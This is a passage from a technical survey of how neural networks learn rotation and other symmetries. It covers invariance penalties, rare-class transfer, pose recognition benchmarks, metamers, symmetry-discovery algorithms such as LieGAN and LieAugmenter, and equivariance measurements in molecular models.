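Moskalev and colleagues explain the drawback with a network that only multiplies the picture by a matrix W. The penalty for a picture x and its rotated copy gx is half the squared length of W(x − gx). Gradient descent on this penalty shrinks the network's response to the difference between the two pictures and never enlarges its response to anything else. The difference between a digit and its rotated copy consists of strokes, and the network probably needs some of the same strokes to tell digits apart. The proof covers only this network with one picture and one rotation, but the larger networks trained with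 the penalty also responded less to input changes of any kind, which is consistent with the proof.

In the test where digits gradually turned into clothing, the network trained with the penalty stayed invariant and the one trained with augmentation alone did not. But for rotations, the network trained with the penalty did not keep its accuracy any better. A network that responds weakly to everything will pass a test of invariance on unfamiliar pictures without having learned anything useful about them, which affects how to interpret this result.

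A more recent method suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) moves a pretrained network's weights towards values that respect the symmetry, by an adjustable amount. On ImageNet, this both reduced the equivariance error and improved performance. The method restricts the weights directly, whereas the penalty only discourages a response, which gradient descent can reduce by making the network less sensitive in general.

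### Invariance in rare classes

In many real datasets, a few classes have most of the examples. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) tested whether classifiers apply an invariance learned from common classes to rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828, or 61% of the training set, and the smallest had 5.

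In one version of the dataset, the researchers rotated each character by a random angle. In a second they varied the brightness of the background, and in a third the thickness of the strokes. None of these changes affects which character an image shows. The researchers made 30 training sets for each version and varied which characters were rare, so that the results would not depend on a few difficult characters. They then transformed new test images and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

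In all three versions, invariance weakened as classes got smaller. This also happened when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them, so the variety of transformations mattered more than the number of characters. Showing the rare examples more often helped somewhat, but it could not add angles missing from the data.

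A class with five examples covers very little of its orbits. The large classes contain thousands of examples showing that the angle doesn't matter, but the classifiers made little use of them. This is consistent with the kernel explanation of missing poses, in which other classes help only to the extent that they resemble the class with the missing poses, although Zhou and colleagues leave the cause open.

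Their remedy was to learn the transformations separately from the classes:

1. Train a generative network on the whole dataset to turn one image into varied versions of itself, without telling it the classes.
2. Use this network to make new versions of images from the small classes, keeping their labels.
3. Train the classifier on a mixture of original and generated images.

The generative network learns how to change images mostly from the large classes, but it can apply the same changes to images from small ones. On a dataset of German traffic signs, average accuracy across classes rose from 64.5% to 75.2% when the classifier was also trained on rare classes more often, and from 77.3% to 81.4% with a training loss designed for classes of uneven size. On small photographs in 10 or 100 classes, the gains were mostly between one and three percentage points, and a standard set of augmentations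 sometimes did better.

The remedy works only if the generative network can learn the transformation and preserve the class. Zhou and colleagues did not try it on rotation, because they knew of no successful attempt to teach rotation to a network of this type. The remedy brought no improvement on photographs of 8,142 species, possibly because the generated images lost the details that distinguish species. It also assumes that a change that preserves one class preserves them all, but a half turn that leaves a 0 unchanged turns a 6 into a 9.

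### Objects in unusual poses

Turning a solid object, unlike turning a flat picture, can hide its most recognizable parts. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used images of 51 kinds of object, made from 3D computer models, in upright and unusual poses. People and networks chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

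Five leading image networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on turned ones. People with unlimited time to look scored 98.9% on the turned objects, while the best of the five networks scored only 70.1%, despite having trained on 3.6 billion images.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. On the poses EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still well below the nearly perfect human score.

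People also did much worse when they had little time. When each image appeared for only 40 milliseconds before a pattern replaced it, they scored 69.8% on turned objects, close to the networks' scores. But they made different mistakes. The networks labelled a turned stretcher as a matchstick, for example, probably because its legs resemble matchsticks. People usually labelled it correctly, which suggests they relied more on the overall shape.

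Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, varied more. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 97.7% and 96.6% on the turned objects, about as well as people. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine why the Gemini models did so well. These models may have learned from more images of turned objects, or from these same objects, which were available online.

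A later result shows that the right training data can close a gap of this kind. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and networks had to find the picture that showed a different object from the others. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect performance scores 100%, people scored 78.9% and VGGT, a network trained on multiple views, scored 83.0%. DINOv2, which was trained on single images and is the first stage of VGGT, scored 28.5% by itself. Some of the objects were abstract shapes without names, so recognizing familiar categories was not enough.

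Other recent tests measure whether vision-language models can both recognize a rotated object and reason about the rotation. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs were true rotations, so guessing would again give 50% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the two commercial models tested, both released in 2025.

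| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Printed English letters | 74.3% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content instead of geometry. The results only partly fit this, because GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the 50 scripts, many of them rare, than on printed English letters. The rotation angles also differed, with objects turned by multiples of 90 degrees and characters by 10 to 90 degrees.

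Most of the mistakes on characters were rejections of true rotations. GPT-5.2 accepted 53% of the rotated pairs of printed letters and rejected 95% of the pairs with different letters. The wording of the question may have contributed. After Qiu and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 one matching pair and one non-matching pair as examples, it accepted 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, with hardly any more false matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve.

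The models identified the objects almost perfectly in the same pairs of photographs. This is weak evidence of rotation invariance, because each pair included the unrotated photograph, and a model could have identified the object from that alone.

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that many models could read a piece of text both upright and after a half turn. But when the models saw only the upright text and had to predict what it would look like after a half turn, their accuracy was close to zero, and their answers tended towards the original text. A model can therefore recognize both views without being able to work out one from the other.

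### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also have the opposite fault, a spurious invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet without changing a network's hidden activations.

They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. If one part of a digit is enough to identify it throughout the training set, using the rest does little to reduce the loss. Someone can then change the rest until the digit becomes a different one without changing the network's prediction.

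*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compares the invariances of networks with those of people. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. To make one for a network, the researchers record the activations that a natural image produces in one layer, then adjust a synthetic image until it produces the same activations. The later layers then receive the same input for both images, so the network gives them the same label. People then try to name what the synthetic image shows.

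*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the results of tests on more than a dozen image networks, using 16 kinds of object. People could still make some sense of metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at recognizing them. Tests with spoken words on two networks that process sound gave the same result.

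An image that looks like noise to everyone doesn't show a dog, so a network that labels it "dog" is ignoring differences that matter. Such images reveal a spurious invariance, but they don't show how often it causes mistakes, because they come from a deliberate search and a network may never receive one in ordinary use.

Feather and colleagues also found that people tend to recognize a network's metamers when other networks do too, which suggests that some of these invariances are peculiar to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images made to match the activations of several networks at once looked more natural than metamers of a single network. If each network ignores different things, an image that matches all their activations must keep more of what the task requires.

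Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. Of the methods Feather and colleagues tried, it made metamers most recognizable to people, although people still recognized them less well than the networks did. However, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that adversarial training can make a spurious invariance worse. Networks trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small changes that altered the true label.

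These findings are compatible. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns that people don't notice, so a synthetic image has to match the original in more visible ways. But it treats any pixel change below a set size as harmless, and some of those changes alter the meaning of an image. If a short stroke turns one digit into another and falls within the size limit, the training teaches the network to ignore it.

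## Algorithms that search for unknown symmetries

Researchers can test whether a classifier is invariant to rotation only if they think of rotation first, but some algorithms search for transformations that nobody has specified. Some of these algorithms extract symmetries from a network after ordinary training, so their results are evidence about what that network learned. Others learn the transformations during training, using parameters that engineers have reserved for a symmetry. An ordinary network has no such parameters, so success with this method shows what a learner designed to look for symmetries can find in the data.

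### Generators of continuous transformations

The rotations of a picture by every possible angle form a continuous group, or Lie group. An algorithm can't test infinitely many rotations, but it can look for one matrix that produces them all. The matrix for a rotation by an angle θ has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). For a very small angle ε, measured in radians, cos ε is almost 1 and sin ε is almost ε. The rotation is then nearly

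I + εL, where L has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0)

and I is the identity matrix. L is called the generator of the rotations. It turns the point (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁), which is the direction in which the point starts to move. Repeating the small step gives larger rotations. A thousand steps of 0.09 degrees make a quarter turn that enlarges the picture by only about 0.1%, and as the steps shrink the result approaches the exact rotation, written exp(θL).

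The identity matrix generates changes of scale, and a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) generates shears. Rotations in three dimensions need three generators, one for each axis. Weighted sums of these three also generate rotations, so any three linearly independent sums describe the group equally well. Generators cannot produce reflections, because no series of small steps turns a picture into its mirror image.

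### Reading generators from a trained network

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, extract generators from any network whose output varies smoothly with its input. If f is the network's output and L generates a symmetry, moving x a little in the direction Lx must leave the output unchanged:

∇f(x) · Lx = 0

Here ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each number in the input. Each training example gives one such equation, whose unknowns are the entries of L. The matrices that satisfy all the equations form a null space, which standard software can find.

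Suppose the network has learned f(x) = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, and L has the rows (a, b) and (c, d). The gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂). The equation reduces to a = 0 at the point (1, 0) and to d = 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1) it then reduces to b + c = 0. The only solutions are multiples of the rotation generator, so the algorithm finds the rotational symmetry without having rotations specified in advance.

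A real network satisfies the equations only approximately, so the algorithm ranks candidate generators by how much the network's output changes along them. Moskalev and colleagues report two scores. The first is the change along the best candidate, which measures how invariant the network is. The second is the distance between a recovered generator and the nearest true one.

They first trained an ordinary network on a formula that depends only on the lengths of two five-dimensional vectors and the angle between them. The recovered generators were almost exactly those of five-dimensional rotation, even when the training set was small. More training examples made the network more invariant. As a check, they applied the method to an untrained network with the symmetry built in, and both scores were zero.

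Symmetries are harder to find in images, because a generator acting freely on the pixels of a 28-by-28 image has more than 600,000 entries. The researchers therefore allowed only transformations that move the pixels' positions through a 2-by-2 matrix, which left four unknowns. They then compared a two-layer network trained on rotated digits with a six-layer network that had four times as many parameters. Neither network was fully invariant. The method found rotation in both, but the rotation it found in the smaller network was mixed with some scaling and slanting.

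A larger comparison used networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters and one to five hidden layers. Networks with more parameters were more invariant, and their generators were closer to true rotation. For a given number of parameters, deeper networks were more invariant than wider ones, but beyond three hidden layers the accuracy of the generator fluctuated. More accurate classifiers tended to be more invariant and to have more accurate generators, but the correlations were only −0.49 and −0.31, so networks with similar classification accuracy could differ considerably in symmetry.

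This is good evidence that ordinary networks trained on every angle learn something close to rotation. But like the Lie derivative, the equations describe only infinitesimal rotations, and only at the training examples.

*Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) uses a similar null-space calculation to find both the generators and their number. *AtlasD* (2025) also extracts symmetries from trained predictors, and adds a search for transformations that small steps can't reach. On particle-physics data, it found a mirror reflection but had difficulty finding time reversal, because every momentum in the dataset has a positive time component.

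### Recovering a multiplication table from weights

For finite groups, we can sometimes read the whole multiplication table off a network's weights. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that if certain networks are invariant to a finite group, their weights must form the group's Fourier transform. For a cyclic group the weights are waves, and for other groups they are matrices from the irreducible representations, like those in networks trained on group products.

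The cyclic case has a short proof. The neuron multiplies n inputs by complex weights, adds the results and outputs the squared size of the sum. If shifting the inputs by one place never changes the output, shifting the weights by one place doesn't either. Two lists of weights give the same output for every input only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number of size 1, so the shift must multiply all the weights by some such number u. After n shifts the weights return to their original positions, so uⁿ = 1 and the weights trace out a wave.

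Each group element now has a list of weights, one from each neuron. For addition modulo 4, the lists are:

| Element | Weights in the four neurons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, i, −1, −i |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, −i, −1, i |

Multiplying the lists for 1 and 2 entry by entry gives the list for 3, which matches 1 + 2 = 3. Repeating this for every pair recovers the full table.

The theorem requires the weights applied to the input to be complex numbers, and the input to consist of one or more complete sets of values, with one value per group element in each set. Two weight settings of the same size must not compute the same function unless they differ only by a factor like u (or a unitary matrix, for groups in which order matters). To recover the table, the neurons' weight lists must also be orthogonal, and the weights for the identity element must be fixed at 1. Invariance and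 orthogonality need only hold approximately, within stated limits. Marchetti and colleagues show that some standard networks with a complex first layer meet the conditions, but they don't know whether networks with attention do.

In their experiments, the network was trained on pairs of random signals related by an unknown group element, to produce similar outputs for both signals. It recovered the multiplication tables of the cyclic group with six elements, the group of permutations of three objects, and a group made of three independent two-way switches. When they added noise, most runs still gave the correct table until the noise was about half as large as the signal.

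The network was given much of the information it needed to find the group. The signals in every training pair were related by the group, so the data directly showed which signals should count as equivalent. The engineers also set the sizes of the weight matrices to match the group's irreps. Only two groups have six elements, and their irreps have different sizes, so those sizes alone determined which multiplication table was correct. The group of switches is a better test, because two other groups of eight elements have irreps of the same sizes.

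### Learning the range of a known transformation

Augerino, a method from Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, starts from a list of familiar transformations and learns how far each can go without changing the answer. For pictures the list contains horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, horizontal and vertical scaling, and slanting. During training, the algorithm transforms each picture by random amounts within adjustable limits θ, and gradient descent changes these limits along with the network's weights w:

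loss = average over g of ℓ(f_w(gx)) − λ‖θ‖²

where g is a random transformation within the limits and ℓ is the ordinary classification error. Without the last term, nothing would encourage the limits to widen, because recognizing a chair at unseen angles doesn't improve the fit to the training pictures. The last term rewards wide limits, and the classification error stops them from growing once transformed pictures become confusable with another class.

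Benton and colleagues scored the method by comparing the learned limits with the correct ones:

- On digits rotated to every angle, it learned a range covering the full circle, and the network reached 98.9% accuracy.
- On two video-game characters whose labels also depended on whether they were upright or upside down, it learned the correct limit of 45 degrees in either direction.
- On faces labelled with their angle of rotation, where any added rotation makes the label wrong, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees.

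The Augerino paper reports that its results hardly depended on λ, but later papers disagree. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) found that a large λ can widen the limits to their maximum before the classifier has learned anything, which mixes the classes together. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reproduced the 45-degree result with Augerino, but its own method missed the correct angle when it used Augerino's widening term.

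*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2022) avoids the extra term by using Bayesian model selection. The method chooses the limits that make the training labels most probable, averaged over the network's possible weights. Suppose each of the eight views of a chair can have one of two labels. A model that labels each view independently gives the correct set of labels a probability of 1/256, while a rotation-invariant model gives it 1/2. The method can therefore select the invariant model using only the training data. The average has to be approximated for a deep network, but the method still improved test accuracy by up to 8 to 10 percentage points.

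Augerino also uses the same limits for every class, a weakness that *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out. A 0 is still a 0 at any rotation, but a 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, so a shared limit is either too narrow for the 0 or too wide for the 6. The limits also depend on which classes are in the data. If a training set had 6s but no 9s, a half turn would cause no errors, and the widening term would push the network towards a spurious invariance.

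### Learning the generators themselves

LieGAN, from Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, doesn't start from a list of familiar transformations. It learns the entries of several generators L₁, L₂ and so on, and combines them with random weights to produce a transformation g. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell original examples from transformed ones. The generators change so as to make this harder:

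minimize over L, maximize over D: average of [log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(gx, gy))] + λ·(similarity of original and transformed examples) + η·(overlap between generators)

The similarity term prevents the algorithm from choosing a transformation that does nothing, and the overlap term prevents it from learning the same generator several times. When a symmetry leaves the label y unchanged, gy is y.

The researchers tested LieGAN on simulated pairs of bodies orbiting each other. They compared each learned generator with the true one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. LieGAN scored 0.9998, while a version of Augerino that they had modified to search all matrices scored 0.4880. Choosing limits for known transformations is therefore much easier than finding unknown transformations.

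Their most ambitious test used jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. The task was to tell jets produced by top quarks from other jets. The answer doesn't depend on the observer's orientation or constant velocity, so the task is symmetric under the Lorentz group. This group has three generators for rotations and three for boosts, which are changes of velocity. If we keep only energy E and one component of momentum p, the generator of a boost is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the boost leaves E² − p² unchanged.

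LieGAN could learn up to seven generators. It approximately recovered the six generators of the Lorentz group, along with a seventh, outside the group, that scales energy and momentum together. The researchers calculated which quantity the learned generators preserve and compared it with the true one. The cosine similarity was 0.9975, ignoring an irrelevant sign. They then built the learned symmetry into a classifier, which reached 93.8% accuracy. The same kind of classifier scored 94.0% with the exact symmetry and 93.4% with none, so accuracy on this task is weak evidence of whether the learned symmetry is right.

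LieAugmenter, from Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka (2025), in *LieAugmenter*, replaces the discriminator with the predictor itself. It learns the generators and a predictor f together:

loss = α·(error of f(x) against y) + β·(error of f(gx) against gy) + λ·(similarity of original and transformed examples) + ν·(size of the generators' entries) + η·(overlap between generators)

If a transformation changes the true answer, the predictor can't match all the transformed examples to their labels, and the resulting error pushes the generators away from that transformation. The table compares the methods on digits at familiar angles, digits at unfamiliar angles, and the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital in QM9. In the unfamiliar-angle experiment, the training digits were within 90 degrees of upright and the test digits were outside that range. The digit experiments used the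 modified Augerino, and the molecule experiment used the original.

| Method | Familiar angles | Unfamiliar angles | Error in energy (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.2% | 55.2% | 52.7 |
| True symmetry supplied | 99.1% | 99.1% | 36.5 |
| Augerino | 96.9% | 57.7% | 38.3 |
| LieGAN | 98.7% | 91.6% | 43.5 |
| LieAugmenter | 99.1% | 90.8% | 37.1 |

At unfamiliar angles, LieAugmenter's average accuracy was about eight points lower than with the true symmetry and varied considerably between runs, although Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe the two as matching. LieAugmenter recovered the rotation generator more reliably than LieGAN, whose generators got worse and less consistent when half the angles were missing.

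Even so, the improvement from 55% to about 91% is large, given that no training digit was upside down. It probably comes from learning a single generator for all the digits from small rotations, which can then be repeated to produce large ones. The method assumes that if a small transformation leaves an image's label unchanged, repeating it will too. This is wrong for a printed 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

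### Symmetries of the data and symmetries of the task

Adversarial methods use a discriminator to check whether transformed data look like the original data, so they find distribution symmetries. *SymmetryGAN* (2021) searches for transformations that preserve a distribution of inputs. It would therefore wrongly accept the half turn that swaps printed 6s and 9s. LieGAN is less likely to make this error because its discriminator also receives the labels, and an upside-down 6 still labelled "6" looks like a mislabelled 9. With correct labels and a perfect discriminator, any transformation that passes is a true symmetry for the inputs the data cover. Real discriminators are imperfect, which may be why the extra scaling generator passed.

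LieGAN is more likely to miss symmetries. If all the photographs in a dataset show upright mugs, the discriminator easily detects the sideways ones, and the algorithm rejects rotation. For transformations that preserve volume, the theorem guaranteeing that LieGAN can find the full symmetry group requires the data to be spread evenly over every orbit. No dataset can meet this condition for the Lorentz group, because boosts have no upper limit and a probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite range. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition often fails in practice and prove the weaker result that, under some assumptions, a partly correct symmetry gives a lower loss than a wrong one.

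LieAugmenter relies on labels rather than on how often inputs occur, so upright mugs in the data don't count against rotation. But the data also don't count against a wrong transformation that moves examples to a region with no other examples, because a flexible predictor can learn to give them their old labels there. The theorem for LieAugmenter excludes this case by assuming that transformed inputs stay within the set of allowed inputs and that only the true function minimizes the prediction error.

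### Several answers that fit equally well

Under those assumptions, the theorem guarantees that the learned transformations are true symmetries, but not that the algorithm has found all of them. Any subgroup of the true group fits equally well. For a molecule's energy, an algorithm that has found only rotations about a vertical axis has the same prediction and equivariance errors as one that has found every rotation. The extra terms in the loss are meant to break such ties. LieGAN also needs a person to choose the number of generators. When *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* raised this number from seven to nine on the top-quark data, the error measuring overlap among LieGAN's generators nearly doubled.

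The two orbiting bodies are a more concrete example of ambiguity. They have equal masses and circle their common centre, so each is always opposite the other. When Yang and colleagues let the generator mix the two bodies' coordinates, LieGAN learned a different matrix that has the same effect as rotation on these data but would not work if the masses were unequal. The algorithm could not distinguish the general law from this peculiarity of the training examples. A network with the alternative matrix built in had nearly four times the prediction error.

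Different matrices can also describe the same group, which complicates scoring. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) disguised the top-quark data by converting each set of four numbers into a much larger input. The learned generators didn't match the usual Lorentz matrices, so the researchers compared how the generators combine. They calculated L₁L₂ − L₂L₁ for each pair and wrote the result in terms of the other generators. The pattern resembled that of the Lorentz group.

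In nearly all these tests, the researchers knew the correct answer beforehand and could choose the search space, the number of generators and the score to suit it. Results are harder to interpret without a known answer. *SymmetryGAN*, for example, found many individual rotations that preserved a set of collider data but could not identify the group they belonged to.

One way to check these algorithms is to test them on data with less symmetry, or none. Santos-Escriche and colleagues generated labels with a random network that had no continuous symmetry. LieGAN and the modified Augerino still produced matrices full of nonzero entries. LieAugmenter produced matrices with a single large entry, whose position changed from run to run. This change is a useful warning sign, but researchers can see it only if they repeat the experiment.

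*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a simulated world that is symmetric under all three-dimensional rotations with one that is symmetric only under rotations about a single axis. Its procedure found three generators in the first world and one in the second, and it identified the correct axis. When the researchers forced the procedure to return three generators for the second world, the error was about 16 billion times larger than in the first. A gap that large is possible only in a nearly noiseless simulation.

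### Local, nonlinear and partial symmetries

*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) proves that an algorithm can identify an unknown symmetry group from labelled data in reasonable computing time if that group is part of a known finite group. For example, an algorithm that starts from the eight rotations of a picture could find that only the half turn preserves the labels. The proof doesn't extend to infinite groups.

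*Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and Prathosh AP, 2026) trains one system on many functions so that it can find the symmetries of a new function from a few samples. The system learns only to estimate the function from its samples, then uses exact mathematics to find the symmetries from that estimate. The main test used functions on a sphere in five-dimensional space, whose symmetries had zero to ten independent generators. The system trained on 40,005 functions and was more reliable than methods that analyse each function separately, especially when samples were scarce.

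Some algorithms also search for symmetries whose direction changes from place to place. A walker on a hillside can stay at the same height by following a contour line, even though no single rotation or shift describes the path. Finding a symmetry of this kind is less informative, because every smooth landscape has contour lines. In three dimensions, a single measured quantity stays constant along a whole plane of directions at each point, and a second quantity is needed to narrow the plane to a line. Karjol and colleagues therefore use several measurements at once. Finding one matrix that is valid everywhere is more informative, because most functions have no such matrix.

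Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LieDiscover*, search for nonlinear symmetries of differential equations. Earlier methods wrote each generator as a combination of functions from a fixed list, so they couldn't find one that required a function outside the list. LieDiscover builds the list as it goes:

1. Estimate the differential equation from the data.
2. Have a neural network propose a new expression, such as x² or e⁻ᵗ, and add it to the list.
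3. Solve the null-space equations to count the independent generators that the list can now express.
4. Reward the network for expressions that are short or that increase the count.

A limited sample can make a false generator appear to satisfy the equations. The algorithm therefore accepts a count of generators only if they also work on separate validation data and agree across three random subsets. For a damped version of Burgers' equation, which describes a simple kind of fluid flow, it found a symmetry that shifts the solution in space and lowers its value by the same amount, which decays over time as e⁻ᵗ.

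For the heat equation, the search found nine generators in all three runs. The equation has infinitely many, because adding any solution to another gives a third. Five of the nine describe geometric changes such as shifts and rescaling, and the other four are simple polynomials from this infinite family. The total therefore depends on which expressions the search reached as well as on the equation.

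## Measurements of learned rotation symmetry in models of molecules

Algorithms that search for symmetries are hard to evaluate on real data because often nobody knows the true symmetries. Physicists do know how molecules behave under rotation. Space has no preferred direction, so a molecule's energy is exactly invariant and the forces on its atoms are exactly equivariant. It is also easy to measure how well a model has learned this symmetry, because a computer can rotate atomic coordinates without the blurring that occurs when it rotates images.

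### Splitting the loss in two

For the eight views of the chair, the squared error was the sum of the equivariance error and the error of the average output. Shen and colleagues use the same split to calculate how much of a molecular network's loss comes from broken symmetry. Suppose the true force on an atom is (1, 0). A network predicts the force for two orientations of the molecule, and after rotating the predictions back we get (1.3, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1). Their mean is (1.2, 0), which has a squared error of 0.04. Each prediction differs from the mean by 0.1 in both coordinates, so the spread around the mean is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The squared errors of the two predictions are 0.10 and 0.02, and their average is 0.06, which is exactly 0.04 + 0.02:

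loss = error of the rotation-averaged prediction + equivariance error

This holds for any number of orientations. The error of each prediction is the error of the mean prediction plus that prediction's deviation from the mean. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations do.

In this example, broken symmetry accounts for a third of the loss. Averaging the network's results over many orientations would remove that third. Building in the symmetry could reduce the loss by the same amount if it changed nothing else about the network.

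### Three networks during training

Shen and colleagues tracked this share on held-out molecules for three networks. EScAIP predicts the forces on the atoms of small molecules. Proteína generates protein backbones by starting from random noise and moving the atoms into place step by step. VoxMol removes noise from molecules represented on a cubic grid.

| Network | Share of loss after 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Share later in training |
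|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | about 0.1% | 0.006% at the end |
| Proteína | at most 2% | up to about 6% after a million steps |
| VoxMol | about 2%, down from 80% | 5% to 10% after 50,000 steps |

All three networks learned most of the symmetry within minutes, but the low share of the loss that came from broken symmetry early in training doesn't describe the finished networks. In VoxMol, that share grew because the equivariance error levelled off while the rest of the loss kept falling. In Proteína, the share varied with the stage of generation, from 0.04% at the start to a peak about 90% of the way from noise to finished protein.

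The models learn rotation symmetry early because it is easier than the rest of the task. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, since steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress along the gentle ones. The condition number measures this imbalance. After 500 training steps, it was about 1,000 times smaller for the equivariance error than for the rest of the loss in EScAIP, 100 times smaller in Proteína and 10 times smaller in VoxMol.

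The amount of data had little effect on this first phase. Proteína reached its low point after about the same number of steps with 200 proteins as with 225,000, although that meant going through the small set more than 50 times. Random rotation probably explains this, because it gives each protein a new orientation on every pass. Dataset size mattered more later in training. When EScAIP trained on 500 or 5,000 molecules, its equivariance error fell at first and then kept rising, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a kind of overfitting. With larger datasets, the error continued to fall.

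EScAIP's very low figures are weaker evidence of learning than they look, because its hidden features, unlike those of Proteína and VoxMol, are rotation-invariant by design. Only its last layer can break the symmetry. That layer multiplies the directions to neighbouring atoms by weighted sums of the features, with separate weights for the x, y and z components of the force. The network is equivariant if the three lists of weights are identical, so training only has to make them match.

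### Sorting a network's features by irrep

Domina and colleagues examined the internals of the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which predicts the energy, forces and stress of molecules and materials. PET has no built-in rotation symmetry and is trained on randomly rotated structures.

For rotations in three dimensions, each irrep has an angular order, which is analogous to the frequency of a wave. An order 0 quantity is a single number that rotation doesn't change, such as an energy. An order 1 quantity is an arrow with three components, such as a force. Stress combines orders 0 and 2. Each order also has a "pseudo" version, which rotates the same way but has an extra sign change under mirror reflection.

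To find which irreps a feature contains, the researchers rotate and reflect the input in many ways, record how the feature changes, and extract the part of this record that belongs to each irrep. The squared sizes of the parts add up to the squared size of the whole feature. For example, suppose a feature equals 1 plus the height of a bond of length 1. The constant contributes 1 to the average square over all orientations and the height contributes 1/3, so the feature is 75% order 0 and 25% order 1.

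At the start of training, PET's outputs were almost entirely order 0 for every target. After about 20 epochs, order 1 suddenly became dominant in the predicted forces, and the parts of the predicted energy that varied with orientation dropped almost to zero. Order 2 appeared in the stress only after about 200 epochs. From then on, each output gradually concentrated on the irreps required for its target.

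Even after training, the last hidden layer contained many irreps that the outputs didn't need, and the final linear layer filtered them out. VoxMol's hidden features were even less orderly. Shen and colleagues found that its features for two rotations of the same molecule had a similarity of 0.64, hardly more than the 0.58 for two different molecules. So a network can have nearly equivariant outputs without processing all orientations in the same way, as Moskalev and colleagues also found with digits.

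Domina and colleagues then trained PET on two harder targets. One was a pseudoscalar, a number that rotation doesn't change but reflection multiplies by −1. They computed it from the bonds of 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a small molecule that differs from its mirror image. The network made no progress for about 120 epochs. Then pseudo features appeared throughout its later layers, and both the prediction error and the equivariance error fell steeply. The delay resembles grokking, but here the training error didn't fall during the delay either, so the network hadn't memorized the training data. PET's inputs are ordinary vectors, and a pseudoscalar requires combining at least three of them. The first traces of such combinations are weak, so gradient descent strengthens them slowly.

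The other target was the part of a molecule's electron density with angular order 8. PET failed to learn it in 2,000 epochs, and its equivariance error fell only because it ended up predicting values near zero. The network learned the target when given additional inputs with angular orders up to 4 or 8, but not when the added orders went only up to 2.

A follow-up by the same group, *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), reported more encouraging results for practical targets. The group trained PET on properties such as electric dipoles, magnetic shielding and complete electron densities. Larger networks had lower prediction errors and lower equivariance errors, and the remaining asymmetry had little effect on most of the physical quantities the group calculated from the predictions.

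### Two measures that seem to disagree

For PET, Domina and colleagues compared the equivariance error with the total error of each prediction. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower 2% or less that Shen and colleagues emphasize, because Domina's group compares unsquared errors and Shen's group compares squared ones. In the example with two orientations, the equivariance error is 33% of the total when squared (0.02 out of 0.06) and 58% after taking square roots (0.14 out of 0.24).

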